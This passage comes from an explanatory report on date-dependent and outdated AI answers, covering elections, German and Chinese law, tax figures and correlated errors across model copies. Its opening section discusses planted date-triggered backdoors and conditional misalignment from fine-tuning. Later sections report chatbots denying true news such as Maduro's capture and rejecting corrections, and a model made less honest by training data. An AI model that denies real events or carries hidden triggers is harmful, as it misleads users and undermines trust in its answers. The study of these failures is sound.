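| Planted | Someone trains the model to change its behavior at a date | Only in experiments |
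| Accidental | The training data happens to link a date with a behavior | Related effects in experiments, but no confirmed date-dependent case in a released model |
| Incidental | No particular link to the date, only sensitivity to small changes in the prompt | In ordinary released models |

The evidence for planted backdoors comes from models that researchers modified themselves. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no public case of someone triggering a dormant backdoor to cause damage across many agents.

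A model's behavior could plausibly come to depend on the date by accident, because models learn unintended links between contexts and behaviors. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. In a similar experiment with insecure code, the link remained after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good behavior.

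Training could also link a behavior to a date. Suppose a developer collects careless coding examples in one month and careful ones in the next, and each example includes the date it was collected. The date then predicts which examples are careless, and the model may learn that link. Most such links would do little harm later, because a particular month and year, such as March 2026, won't recur. A link to the month alone would apply again every year. GPT-4's supposed slowdown in December would be an example, but the evidence for it is weak.

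If every training example has the same date, the date can't separate good examples from bad ones, but the behavior could still stay tied to the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when this happens by fine-tuning 120 models with 15 different system prompts. Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behavior learned under a prompt that gave the model a persona far from its usual one more often stayed with that prompt. An ordinary date line barely changes the persona, which suggests that a habit learned under one date would usually spread to all dates. But the study was about personas, and dates may work differently.

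Similar accidents, though not involving dates, have occurred in released models. Ye and colleagues cite a data set of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Zhao and colleagues describe how OpenAI's chatbot mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations after OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona.

The direction of the changes can help distinguish incidental dependence from the other two. Incidental dependence turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, in about equal numbers. If 30 answers changed between two dates and all of them got worse, chance would be a very poor explanation, because 30 fair coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 million attempts. A one-sided change doesn't show whether someone planted it, and finding that out usually requires records of the training data.

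The refusals that a date in the year 3846 caused in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, are hard to classify. The date's effect was strongly one-sided, since Zahran and colleagues found only one answer that changed from wrong to right. Meta may have trained the model on examples of declining questions about events after its cutoff, and the model may have applied that lesson too widely. The refusals would then be accidental rather than incidental, but nobody has traced them to particular training data.

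## Wrong answers after elections and other news

Even without a backdoor, a model can start giving wrong answers on a particular day because the facts have changed. When an office-holder leaves, every copy of the model has the wrong name until a search, a user or the provider supplies the new one. Studies of the 2026 US midterms found that chatbots gave voters outdated information even with web search on, though outdated facts caused only some of their errors.

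### One handover, three possible answers

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Eric Adams as mayor of New York City on January 1, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out five weeks later, with training data ending in August 2025. That data names Adams as mayor many times and should contain nothing about Mamdani's victory in November, so a copy that named the mayor from its weights was out of date on the day of release. Had Anthropic released the same weights in September, the answer would have been correct until Mamdani took office.

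The training text does show that the city would elect a mayor in November 2025. A model that receives the current date can therefore work out that the name may have changed, even though it can't know the result. Its answer in February 2026 could take any of these forms:

| Answer | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The mayor is Eric Adams. | The user gets a wrong name and no warning. |
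| Hedged | It was Eric Adams, but the city has held an election since my training data ended. | The user doesn't get the name but knows to look it up. |
| Denial | Mamdani has not become mayor, and reports that he has are false. | The model rejects the information that would correct it. |

*Invented answers.*

A user can usually correct a stale answer by supplying the new name. Correction is harder when the model denies that the event happened, because it rejects the correction as false. Elections have fixed dates, which give a model a reason to hedge, but coups and sudden deaths are unscheduled, so the old answer may seem safe.

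### The capture of Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early on January 3, 2026, and President Trump announced the capture a few hours later. When WIRED asked ChatGPT about it that morning, the chatbot answered, "That didn't happen" (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*). Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes more of the reply, which said Maduro was still in power and blamed a probable "mix-up" with misleading descriptions of real events. Gemini 3 explained away true reports in a similar way in its reasoning.

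Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. No model could have learned of the raid in training, so the difference probably came from whether each chatbot searched and what it found. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) points out that these services can answer time-sensitive questions but may not be optimized for them. Chatbots often decide for themselves whether to search. If an event seems impossible given the training data, the model may treat the question as having a false premise and answer without checking.

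WIRED's test shows that the denial lasted at least some hours, but not when it ended. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reprints a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the capture. The conversation may be older than the post, so it is weak evidence that the denial lasted for months. The denial may also have no single end date, because a session with search could give the right answer as soon as news sites had the story, while one without search could repeat the denial until the provider retired the model.

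### Grok and the 2024 ballot deadlines

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, then told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states, which implied that Kamala Harris could not replace him there. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained in August 2024 why this was false. The Democrats had not yet formally nominated Biden, so Harris could appear on the ballot once they nominated her.

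Grok's claim about the deadlines was a response to news, but it was not a stale answer because it had never been true. An example of a stale answer would be that Biden was still running.

On August 5, five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many states, wrote an open letter to X's owner, Elon Musk. They asked him to have Grok send voters to CanIVote.org, a site with official voting information. Later that month, X changed Grok to show a link to Vote.gov, a federal site, before its answers to election questions. The link gave users a current source, but Grok could still make false statements below it.

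### Writing the result into the system prompt

After the 2024 election, Anthropic added the result to its apps' system prompts, which it describes as a way to provide up-to-date information. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from 2025 state that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris and took office on January 20, 2025. They also include an instruction not to mention this unless it is relevant.

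Claude Sonnet 4 has a reported cutoff of January 2025, so its training data extends past the election. But that data included only a few months of text written after the vote, compared with four years written while Biden was president. The added lines make the right answer much more likely, and they apply to every new session in the app as soon as Anthropic changes the prompt.

This works for one very prominent fact. But the 2026 midterms filled all 435 House seats, 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships, and a list of the winners would take up space in every conversation, even those unrelated to politics. The correction also doesn't reach apps that developers build on the API. The added text can become outdated too, since a prompt that names the current president needs another edit when a new one takes office.

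For most election news, Anthropic relies on search instead. Its *Election safeguards update* describes a test of whether questions about the midterms triggered a web search, using more than 200 prompts in three variations each. Search matters more now that the midterms are over, because the company's latest models have a June 2026 cutoff and can't have learned the November results in pre-training.

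### What the midterm studies counted

Several groups tested chatbots on voting questions in 2026. Their headline figures combine outdated answers with other errors, and only one of the studies separates them:

| Study | Web search | Outdated answers | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* | On | 6% | 6% inaccurate, 16% incomplete |
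| Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* | Evidently on, since answers cited web pages | Not separated | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |
| Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* | Evidently on, since guides cited web pages | Not counted | 48% named no congressional district; about 11% named a wrong one |

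*The first row covers English answers to ordinary voter questions, and the second covers questions about how to vote.*

De la Fuente and colleagues did their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization. In June 2026, they asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses. Five of the questions contained false or misleading claims, and the other 15 were ordinary voter questions, such as when to mail a ballot. Analysts compared the answers with official rules and marked an answer as outdated if it presented a past election's details or the old version of a recently changed law as current.

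Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 29% had some problem. More than half of those were incomplete, for example because they left out a deadline, and only about a fifth were outdated. A summary of the TIME article *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes nearly a third of the answers as "incomplete or outdated". The article covers the same study, since ISD (2026) lists it among its press coverage, but the summary makes outdated information sound more common than it was.

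DeepSeek V4 Pro gave more than half of all the outdated English answers. It answered 30 of the 150 English questions (20%) with outdated information. It also treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses. The researchers reached five of the six models through APIs, where a prompt may lack the date line that consumer apps include. Some of these errors could therefore come from the model assuming the wrong year rather than from old web pages.

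It also isn't always clear whether a wrong answer is outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. The researchers treated this as an inaccuracy, but Election Day in 2025 was November 4, so the model may have combined the 2025 date with the year 2026.

ISD chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so these rates are probably higher than a national average. It also asked each question only once per model and language, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

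Gardner describes a larger study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit. The study had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services by late October, with about ten citations per answer. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

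In one error reported in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The wrong deadlines could have come from an earlier election, or Claude could have made them up. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county, and 48% of the guides didn't name the voter's congressional district. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, calls this "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but these guides left out the district rather than giving a wrong one. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% were wrong. Out of every 100 guides, then, about 48 named no district, 41 named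 the right one and 11 named a wrong one.

Some of the wrong districts may have been right in 2024, because several states, including Texas and California, redrew their maps before the midterms. The Post didn't count such cases. It did find one clearly outdated answer, in which Google's AI Mode listed Representative Steny Hoyer of Maryland as facing a Republican challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January. Other errors were inventions, such as the Senate race ChatGPT added in Missouri, which had none in 2026.

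States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that factual error rates fell from 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in late 2025 to 0% for both in early 2026, although many answers remained incomplete. Its questions were routine, covering topics such as registration and election dates, while ISD deliberately included rules that had recently changed. Chatbots can therefore answer basic voting questions well and still get new rules wrong.

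We don't know how many voters these errors reached. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8% of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information, while Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI for this. The second figure may also include people who saw AI summaries in search results without opening a chatbot.

### Why search didn't prevent these errors

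A model may not use search even when it is turned on. In the ISD study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched before giving these answers.

When a model does search, it may find old pages. Until 2024, the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Any adult US citizen can now be a witness, but in June 2026 models often still gave the old rule. The change was already two years old, so a newer cutoff alone might not have helped. The old rule was in force for longer and probably appears on more pages in training data and search results.

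Arizona's permanent law gives voters five business days after a federal election to fix a signature that doesn't match the one on file. A temporary law for elections from 2024 to 2026 gives them five calendar days instead. An outdated page that quotes the permanent law can look current because it may not mention the temporary one. Five of the six models gave the old deadline. For the November 2026 election, that would be Tuesday, November 10, two days after the real deadline of Sunday, November 8.

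No model got more than 70% of the Arizona answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. The researchers conclude that Arizona's current rules were hard for any model to find, while the Ohio results depended more on each model's ability.

Local differences make the right page harder to identify. Some Arizona counties let people vote at any polling place in the county, while others assign them to one. A model can therefore give a wrong answer while citing an accurate official page for a neighboring county. ChatGPT relied on a largely AI-generated site, whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop," when it gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia.

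Late changes to an election leave little time to update websites. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary to July 21, but in June Muse Spark still gave the date as August 4. A voter who relied on that date would have missed the election by two weeks. Courts can also change a rule without anyone editing the pages that describe it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot only because the voter left the date off the envelope or wrote it incorrectly. Ten months later, all six models still gave the old rule in at least one language.

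Election officials can reduce these errors by removing or clearly labeling old pages and PDFs, as de la Fuente and colleagues recommend. Chatbots can also warn users to check official sources, and most of the Post's voter guides included this warning. But it often came below hundreds of words of confident and partly wrong information, where a voter could easily miss it.

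## Outdated answers about law, tax and regulation

After laws change, models give wrong answers about much more than voting rules. A superseded law usually still governs events that happened while it was in force, so a model can wrongly apply an old rule to a recent event or a new rule to an old one. Tests on German and Chinese law show both mistakes. Models also make many mistakes in tax calculations, but outdated knowledge probably explains only some of them.

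### Changes after the cutoff

On February 10, 2025, a German landlord gives a tenant notice. The tenant objects by email ten days later, and the landlord calls the objection invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. The landlord is wrong, because the German Civil Code has accepted objections by email since January 1, 2025. Before then, it required a signed letter.

The case is one of the test questions in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). A language model drafted 697 questions from dated versions of six German statutes, including the income tax act and the code of criminal procedure. A lawyer and two senior law students then kept 312 of them. They rejected questions that had the same answer under both versions of the law.

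For 115 of the questions, the answer depends on a change after November 1, 2024, which is later than the cutoffs of the two models tested on them. The models answered in four settings: without sources, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. Both kinds took the date of the events from the question and searched only law in force on that date. They differed in how they chose paragraphs, so the table combines them:

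| Model | Sources | Correct outcome | Fully correct reasoning | Right version of the law | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | None | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Law in force on the date | 83% | 46–50% | 73–75% | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
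| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Law in force on the date | 83–87% | 50–51% | 70–71% | 0–2 |

*Percentages are shares of answers with a perfect score. The last column counts refusals out of 115 questions.*

A second language model graded the answers, and on a sample its scores agreed well with a legal expert's. The 0% for reasoning counts only perfect scores, and one flaw is enough to lose a perfect score. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning scored about 0.2 out of 1 on average.

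The 40% for correct outcomes is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. A model that applied the old law perfectly would get almost none right, because the old law leads to a different answer. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 46 questions but fully applied the right version of the law on only 16, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes came with a wrong or incomplete application of the law.

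The prompt told both models to decline, in a fixed sentence, if they had too little information. ChatGPT-5.1 never did so without sources, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, or 19% of the time. Even so, Claude answered about 65 questions wrongly, only slightly fewer than ChatGPT-5.1's 69.

Web search gave ChatGPT-5.1 only eight more correct outcomes, perhaps because it didn't always search. When it was given the text of the law in force on the right date, its wrong outcomes fell from 69 to 19. Up to 72% of its errors may therefore have come from applying a rule that had since changed. The true share is probably lower, because the retrieved text would also help a model that had never learned any version of the paragraph.

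### New law applied to old events

In the other 197 questions, an earlier version of the law applies to the events. In one of them, an auditor negligently approves a company's faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company loses 1.2 million euros. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros. The cap is now 1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would award the company 200,000 euros too much.

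Newer models also did poorly on these questions when given no sources. On the 113 questions that involve a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 35% of the time. When given law from the right date, ChatGPT reached 73% and Claude about 80%. Web search raised Claude's score to 64% but lowered ChatGPT's slightly, to 47%.

Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a preference for new law "mixed". With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, but the researchers found no significant difference in the other settings. The comparison is also indirect because it doesn't count how often a wrong answer came from the newest version of the law.

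China's Civil Code replaced older statutes, such as the Contract Law and the Marriage Law, on January 1, 2021, but courts still have to apply the old statutes to many earlier events. For example, a 2023 ruling on a guarantee from 2016 may need the old law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, asked which laws applied, and treated the laws the court had cited as the correct answers.

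Each case gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{laws that the model names in the right version}}{\text{laws named by the model, the court or both}}$$

The two versions of a law count as one entry in the denominator. Suppose a court applied the old Contract Law and the old Security Law. A model that names the old Contract Law but cites the Code's rules on security instead of the old Security Law scores 1/2. If it also adds an irrelevant law, it scores 1/3.

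All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. These figures come from samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, with 82.0% on Code cases and 1.4% on old-statute cases, close to what a model would score if it always cited the Code.

Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code to an old-law case, and at most 14% came from applying an old statute to a new-law case. This is newer-law bias, in which a model applies the latest version of a law it knows to events that an earlier version governs.

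Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, the models answered at least 88% of 50 questions correctly. The models also answered more than 80% of 16 questions correctly when asked which law applies under stated conditions. Both tests offered two options, so guessing would average 50%.

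### Reminding the model about time

If models know the rules but don't use them, a reminder should help. The researchers tried a weak hint, which told the model to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively, and a strong hint, which also summarized the legal rules. Neither gave the answer to the case. The table shows average scores on old-law cases:

| Model | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
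|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 8.2% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 9.2% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 29.2% | 26.4% | 16.4% |

A one-sentence hint about timing multiplied several models' scores. Most still scored below 50%, and the hints lowered the smallest Qwen model's score when it didn't reason.

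The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that pushed models toward older law regardless of the case would do just as well on this test, even if it caused new mistakes on new-law cases. Results for newer models suggest this is a real concern. Without hints, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 32.3% on old-law cases, far above Opus 4.6, but 71.7% on new-law cases, about ten points below Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest old-law score of all the models, at 41.0%, and scored 68.2% on new-law cases.

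### How the two errors fit together

Staleness and newer-law bias can come from the same habit, which is to use the newest version of a law that the model knows. Suppose a law has had three versions and the third took effect after the model's cutoff:

| Version that governs the event | Version the model applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Newer-law bias |
| Second | Second | Correct |
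| Third | Second | Staleness |

A newer model that knows the third version would get the last case right. But it might also apply the third version to events governed by the second, a case the older model got right. Updating a model therefore fixes staleness but can make newer-law bias worse.

The current date alone doesn't determine which version of a law applies. A user who asks in December 2026 about an accident in 2019 may need the law of 2019. A dispute can also involve several dates, such as when the parties signed a contract, when one of them broke it and when the court ruled. The model has to work out which date matters and whether a newer law applies retroactively.

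Models often gave Minnesota's old rule on absentee ballot witnesses two years after it changed, although some of them had probably seen the new one in training. Something similar seems to happen in medicine. Prior and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, *Facts Fade Fast*, which tested eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models often gave the outdated answer, which Vladika and colleagues attribute to the large amount of older literature in the training data.

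The difference may come from how much people have written about each version. China's Civil Code was a major national reform, and by 2026 people had been writing about it for years. A revised treatment recommendation or a small change to a witness rule gets much less attention, so the old version can remain more common in the training data. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

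### Overruled precedents

Courts also change the law by overruling earlier decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which earlier case or cases that decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all of them for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%, while the other three models did so for 33% or less.

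Prior and colleagues cite this work, under the name "LLMs Overruled?", as a test of recency bias, but it mainly tests reading because the answer was always in the prompt. GPT-5 did get 82% right for decisions since 1954 and only 35% for those before 1882. However, old-fashioned legal language could explain the gap, and the earliest group contains only 17 pairs.

The study is still relevant to outdated answers because it shows that having the right document isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always yes, but GPT-5 said no 55 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times.

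### A tax deduction that changed in mid-year

Most US taxpayers subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, from their income before calculating the tax. In October 2024, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set the amounts for 2025. Then a law signed on July 4, 2025, raised them for the whole year, including the months that had already passed. Columbia Gorge News gives the old and new amounts for single filers and couples, and the new ones match the official figures in the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*:

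| Filing status | First set for 2025 | After the July 2025 law | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $15,000 | $15,750 | $16,100 |
| Married, filing jointly | $30,000 | $31,500 | $32,200 |

Suppose a single person earned $70,000 in wages in 2025 and has no other income or deductions. With the old figure, the taxable income is $55,000. With the correct one, it is $54,250. Both amounts fall in the 22% tax bracket, so the overpayment is

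$$(\$15{,}750 - \$15{,}000) \times 0.22 = \$165$$

If 100,000 people in the same position use the old figure, they overpay by $16.5 million in total. 100,000 couples in the 22% bracket would overpay by $33 million.

Tax software and the official form contain the right amount, which would protect many people from the old figure. It is more likely to cause trouble when someone asks a chatbot how much tax to set aside or checks a return by hand.

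Claude Opus 4.6 was released as Americans were filing their 2025 returns. Its training data ends in August 2025, so it could include about nine months of text with the old figure and less than two months with the new one. No published test shows which figure the model gives, but users had good reason to check.

A model can also make the opposite error and give a figure that is too new. Someone who files a late 2025 return in 2027 still needs the 2025 deduction. If the model gave the 2026 figure of $16,100, the deduction would be $350 too large and the same single filer would underpay by $77.

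### New section numbers in India

India's Income-tax Act, 2025, replaced the country's entire 1961 income tax act on April 1, 2026, and renumbered its sections. Section 80C, which lets people deduct life insurance premiums and certain savings, became Section 123. A model without the new act in its training data would cite hundreds of outdated section numbers, even where the rule hardly changed.

The old section numbers are still correct for earlier income. A return for the year that ended in March 2026 falls under the 1961 act, even though people file it after the new act took effect. Someone who prepares that return and plans next year's savings in the same conversation needs Section 80C for the return and Section 123 for the savings.

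### Which tax errors come from outdated knowledge?

Models get many tax questions wrong for reasons unrelated to dates. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on a set of US tax returns and found that they misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible for a tax benefit.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, used returns from this benchmark to test newer models on the 2025 tax year. The models had to get the whole return right:

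| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

The improvement doesn't measure the share of errors due to staleness, because a search can also turn up a tax table or a worked example, which helps even if the model already knows the current law. The two Claude models have reported cutoffs of June 2026, almost a year after the deduction changed, so staleness probably doesn't explain most of their failures, though an earlier effective cutoff for tax law could explain a few.

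Models score much higher when each amount is graded separately. In a September 2026 snapshot of PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests 46 models on US household taxes and benefits, GPT-6 Sol got 95.0% of the amounts exactly right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.7%. This difference in grading can explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks. If a return had 18 amounts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all 18 would be right only $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of the time.

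PolicyBench also shows that some errors don't come from outdated knowledge. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% when the test's settings turned off extended reasoning and 90.0% when they allowed it. Both runs used the same weights, so the model's knowledge was equally old. At least some of the extra errors in the first run must have come from how the model used that knowledge.

A wrong number can itself be a clue. Suppose someone asks for the 2025 standard deduction for a single filer:

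| Answer | Likely error |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Staleness: the amount before the July 2025 law |
| $16,100 | Newer-law bias: the amount for 2026 |
| $31,500 | Wrong filing status: the amount for couples |
| $15,750, followed by the wrong tax | A calculation error or a misread tax table |
| Any other amount | Perhaps an invented figure or one from another year |

A tester could then put the correct amount in the prompt and ask again. If the rest of the answer becomes correct, the model was missing the fact or used the wrong version of it. If the rest is still wrong, current information alone won't fix the problem.

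Few published tests sort errors this way, so their headline figures are of little use for measuring outdated knowledge. For example, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Saturn, the financial technology company that did the research, did not set out to measure outdated knowledge.

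### Who pays for a wrong answer

The person who relies on the answer is usually harmed first. The German tenant might give up a valid objection and move out, and the American taxpayer loses $165 unless someone notices the mistake. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). Pearl.com, which ran the survey, sells access to human professionals and so has an interest in the result. The survey doesn't show how many of the losses involved outdated facts.

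Courts have mostly dealt with AI answers that were invented or simply wrong, and have held whoever used or offered the system responsible. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer appealing a penalty cited nine court decisions that an AI system had made up. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this but still dismissed her appeal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. A business that puts an outdated model on its website could face a similar claim.

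Professionals can't pass the responsibility to the software either. The American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI tells lawyers to verify the output of these tools as thoroughly as the task requires. Farris (2026) argues in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* that accountants now have to correct AI-generated tax errors before they lead to audits.

Tax authorities also offer their own chatbots. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that wrong answers from the IRS's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found the agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable. The IRS therefore can't easily tell how often its chatbots mislead people, let alone how many of the wrong answers were once correct.

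## Why copies of a model make the same error at the same time

A service with an average error rate of 5% may give about 5% wrong answers every day, or it may be nearly always right on most days and wrong a third of the time on a few. A bad day can overwhelm a help desk that easily handles a steady 5%. The pattern depends on how strongly the copies' errors are correlated.

### How correlation changes the number of errors

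Suppose $N$ copies of a model each answer one question, and each is wrong with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if an error in one copy makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if the two are always wrong together. The average number of errors is $Np$ whatever the value of $r$, but the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{errors}) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

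Independent copies have a variance of $Np(1-p)$. Each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of copies adds another $r\,p(1-p)$, and a large service has a huge number of pairs. With a million sessions and $p = 0.05$, the average is 50,000 errors:

| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Chance that a second copy is wrong if one copy is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 218 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 21,800 | 6% |
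| 0.1 | 68,900 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 217,900 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation of the daily error count larger than its average. These figures could come from 34,000 errors a day on 19 days out of 20 and 350,000 on the other day.

However large the number of sessions $N$ is, the share of wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$, which is 6.9 percentage points here. With $r = 0.1$, the share of wrong answers from a million copies varies about as much as the share from ten independent copies.

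Copies of a model make correlated errors because they share the same probability of being wrong, even though they don't influence each other. For a given prompt, each copy samples its tokens independently and is wrong with probability $q$, which depends on the weights and the prompt. This probability differs between questions and can change from day to day, and it changes for every copy at once. The correlation between two copies' errors is the variance of $q$ divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the mean of $q$.

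When a fact goes out of date, $q$ jumps on a known day and stays high. Suppose a country raises its minimum wage on January 1, and a model with an earlier cutoff gives the old wage in 95% of its answers and a figure that is wrong on both days in the rest. If a million people ask on December 31, about 950,000 get the right answer. If they ask on January 1, none of them do, although the model hasn't changed.

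If only one question in 50 concerns the minimum wage and the error rate on the rest stays at 5%, the daily total rises from 50,000 errors to 69,000. That increase is 87 times the standard deviation for independent errors, so a provider that graded every answer correctly would notice it immediately. But a grader can only do that if it has the new figure, and another copy of the same model would mark the old one as correct.

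### Which causes also link different companies' models

| Shared cause | Copies of one model | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identical | Different |
| Date line | Nearly identical in every session | Often the same date, but with unrelated effects |
| Event in the world | Makes every copy outdated at once | Makes every model with an earlier cutoff outdated at once |
| Web text used in training | Identical | Overlapping |

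The small effects of ordinary dates are not consistent across models (the 51% result), and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no common pattern even within a model family that shares a chat template. The date change at midnight is therefore unlikely to change the same answers in different companies' models. A planted date trigger would also normally affect only the model that contains it.

Models from different companies can miss the same event because their cutoffs are often close together. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic all have reported cutoffs before July 2026, so none of them should know about a rule that changed that month. Models can also learn an old rule from the same web sources, even when the rule changed before their cutoffs. This may be why all six models in the ISD study still gave Pennsylvania's old rule on mail ballots in at least one language.

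Research on general knowledge also shows that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

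Sharing a developer raised agreement on Helm by only about 2 percentage points, so it was not the main reason models agreed. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, so as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike.

This agreement rate measures whether the models' wrong answers match, whereas $r$ measures whether they fail on the same questions. Both matter to a user who compares two models, because the user can see that something is wrong if the models fail on different questions or give different wrong answers to the same one. Outdated facts are likely to produce matching errors because the old fact is an obvious wrong answer for both models to give.

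Asking a model from another company helps less than one might expect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that, in a pool of 15 models, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time, these correlations mean that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time if they are from the same family and 49% of the time if they are from different families.

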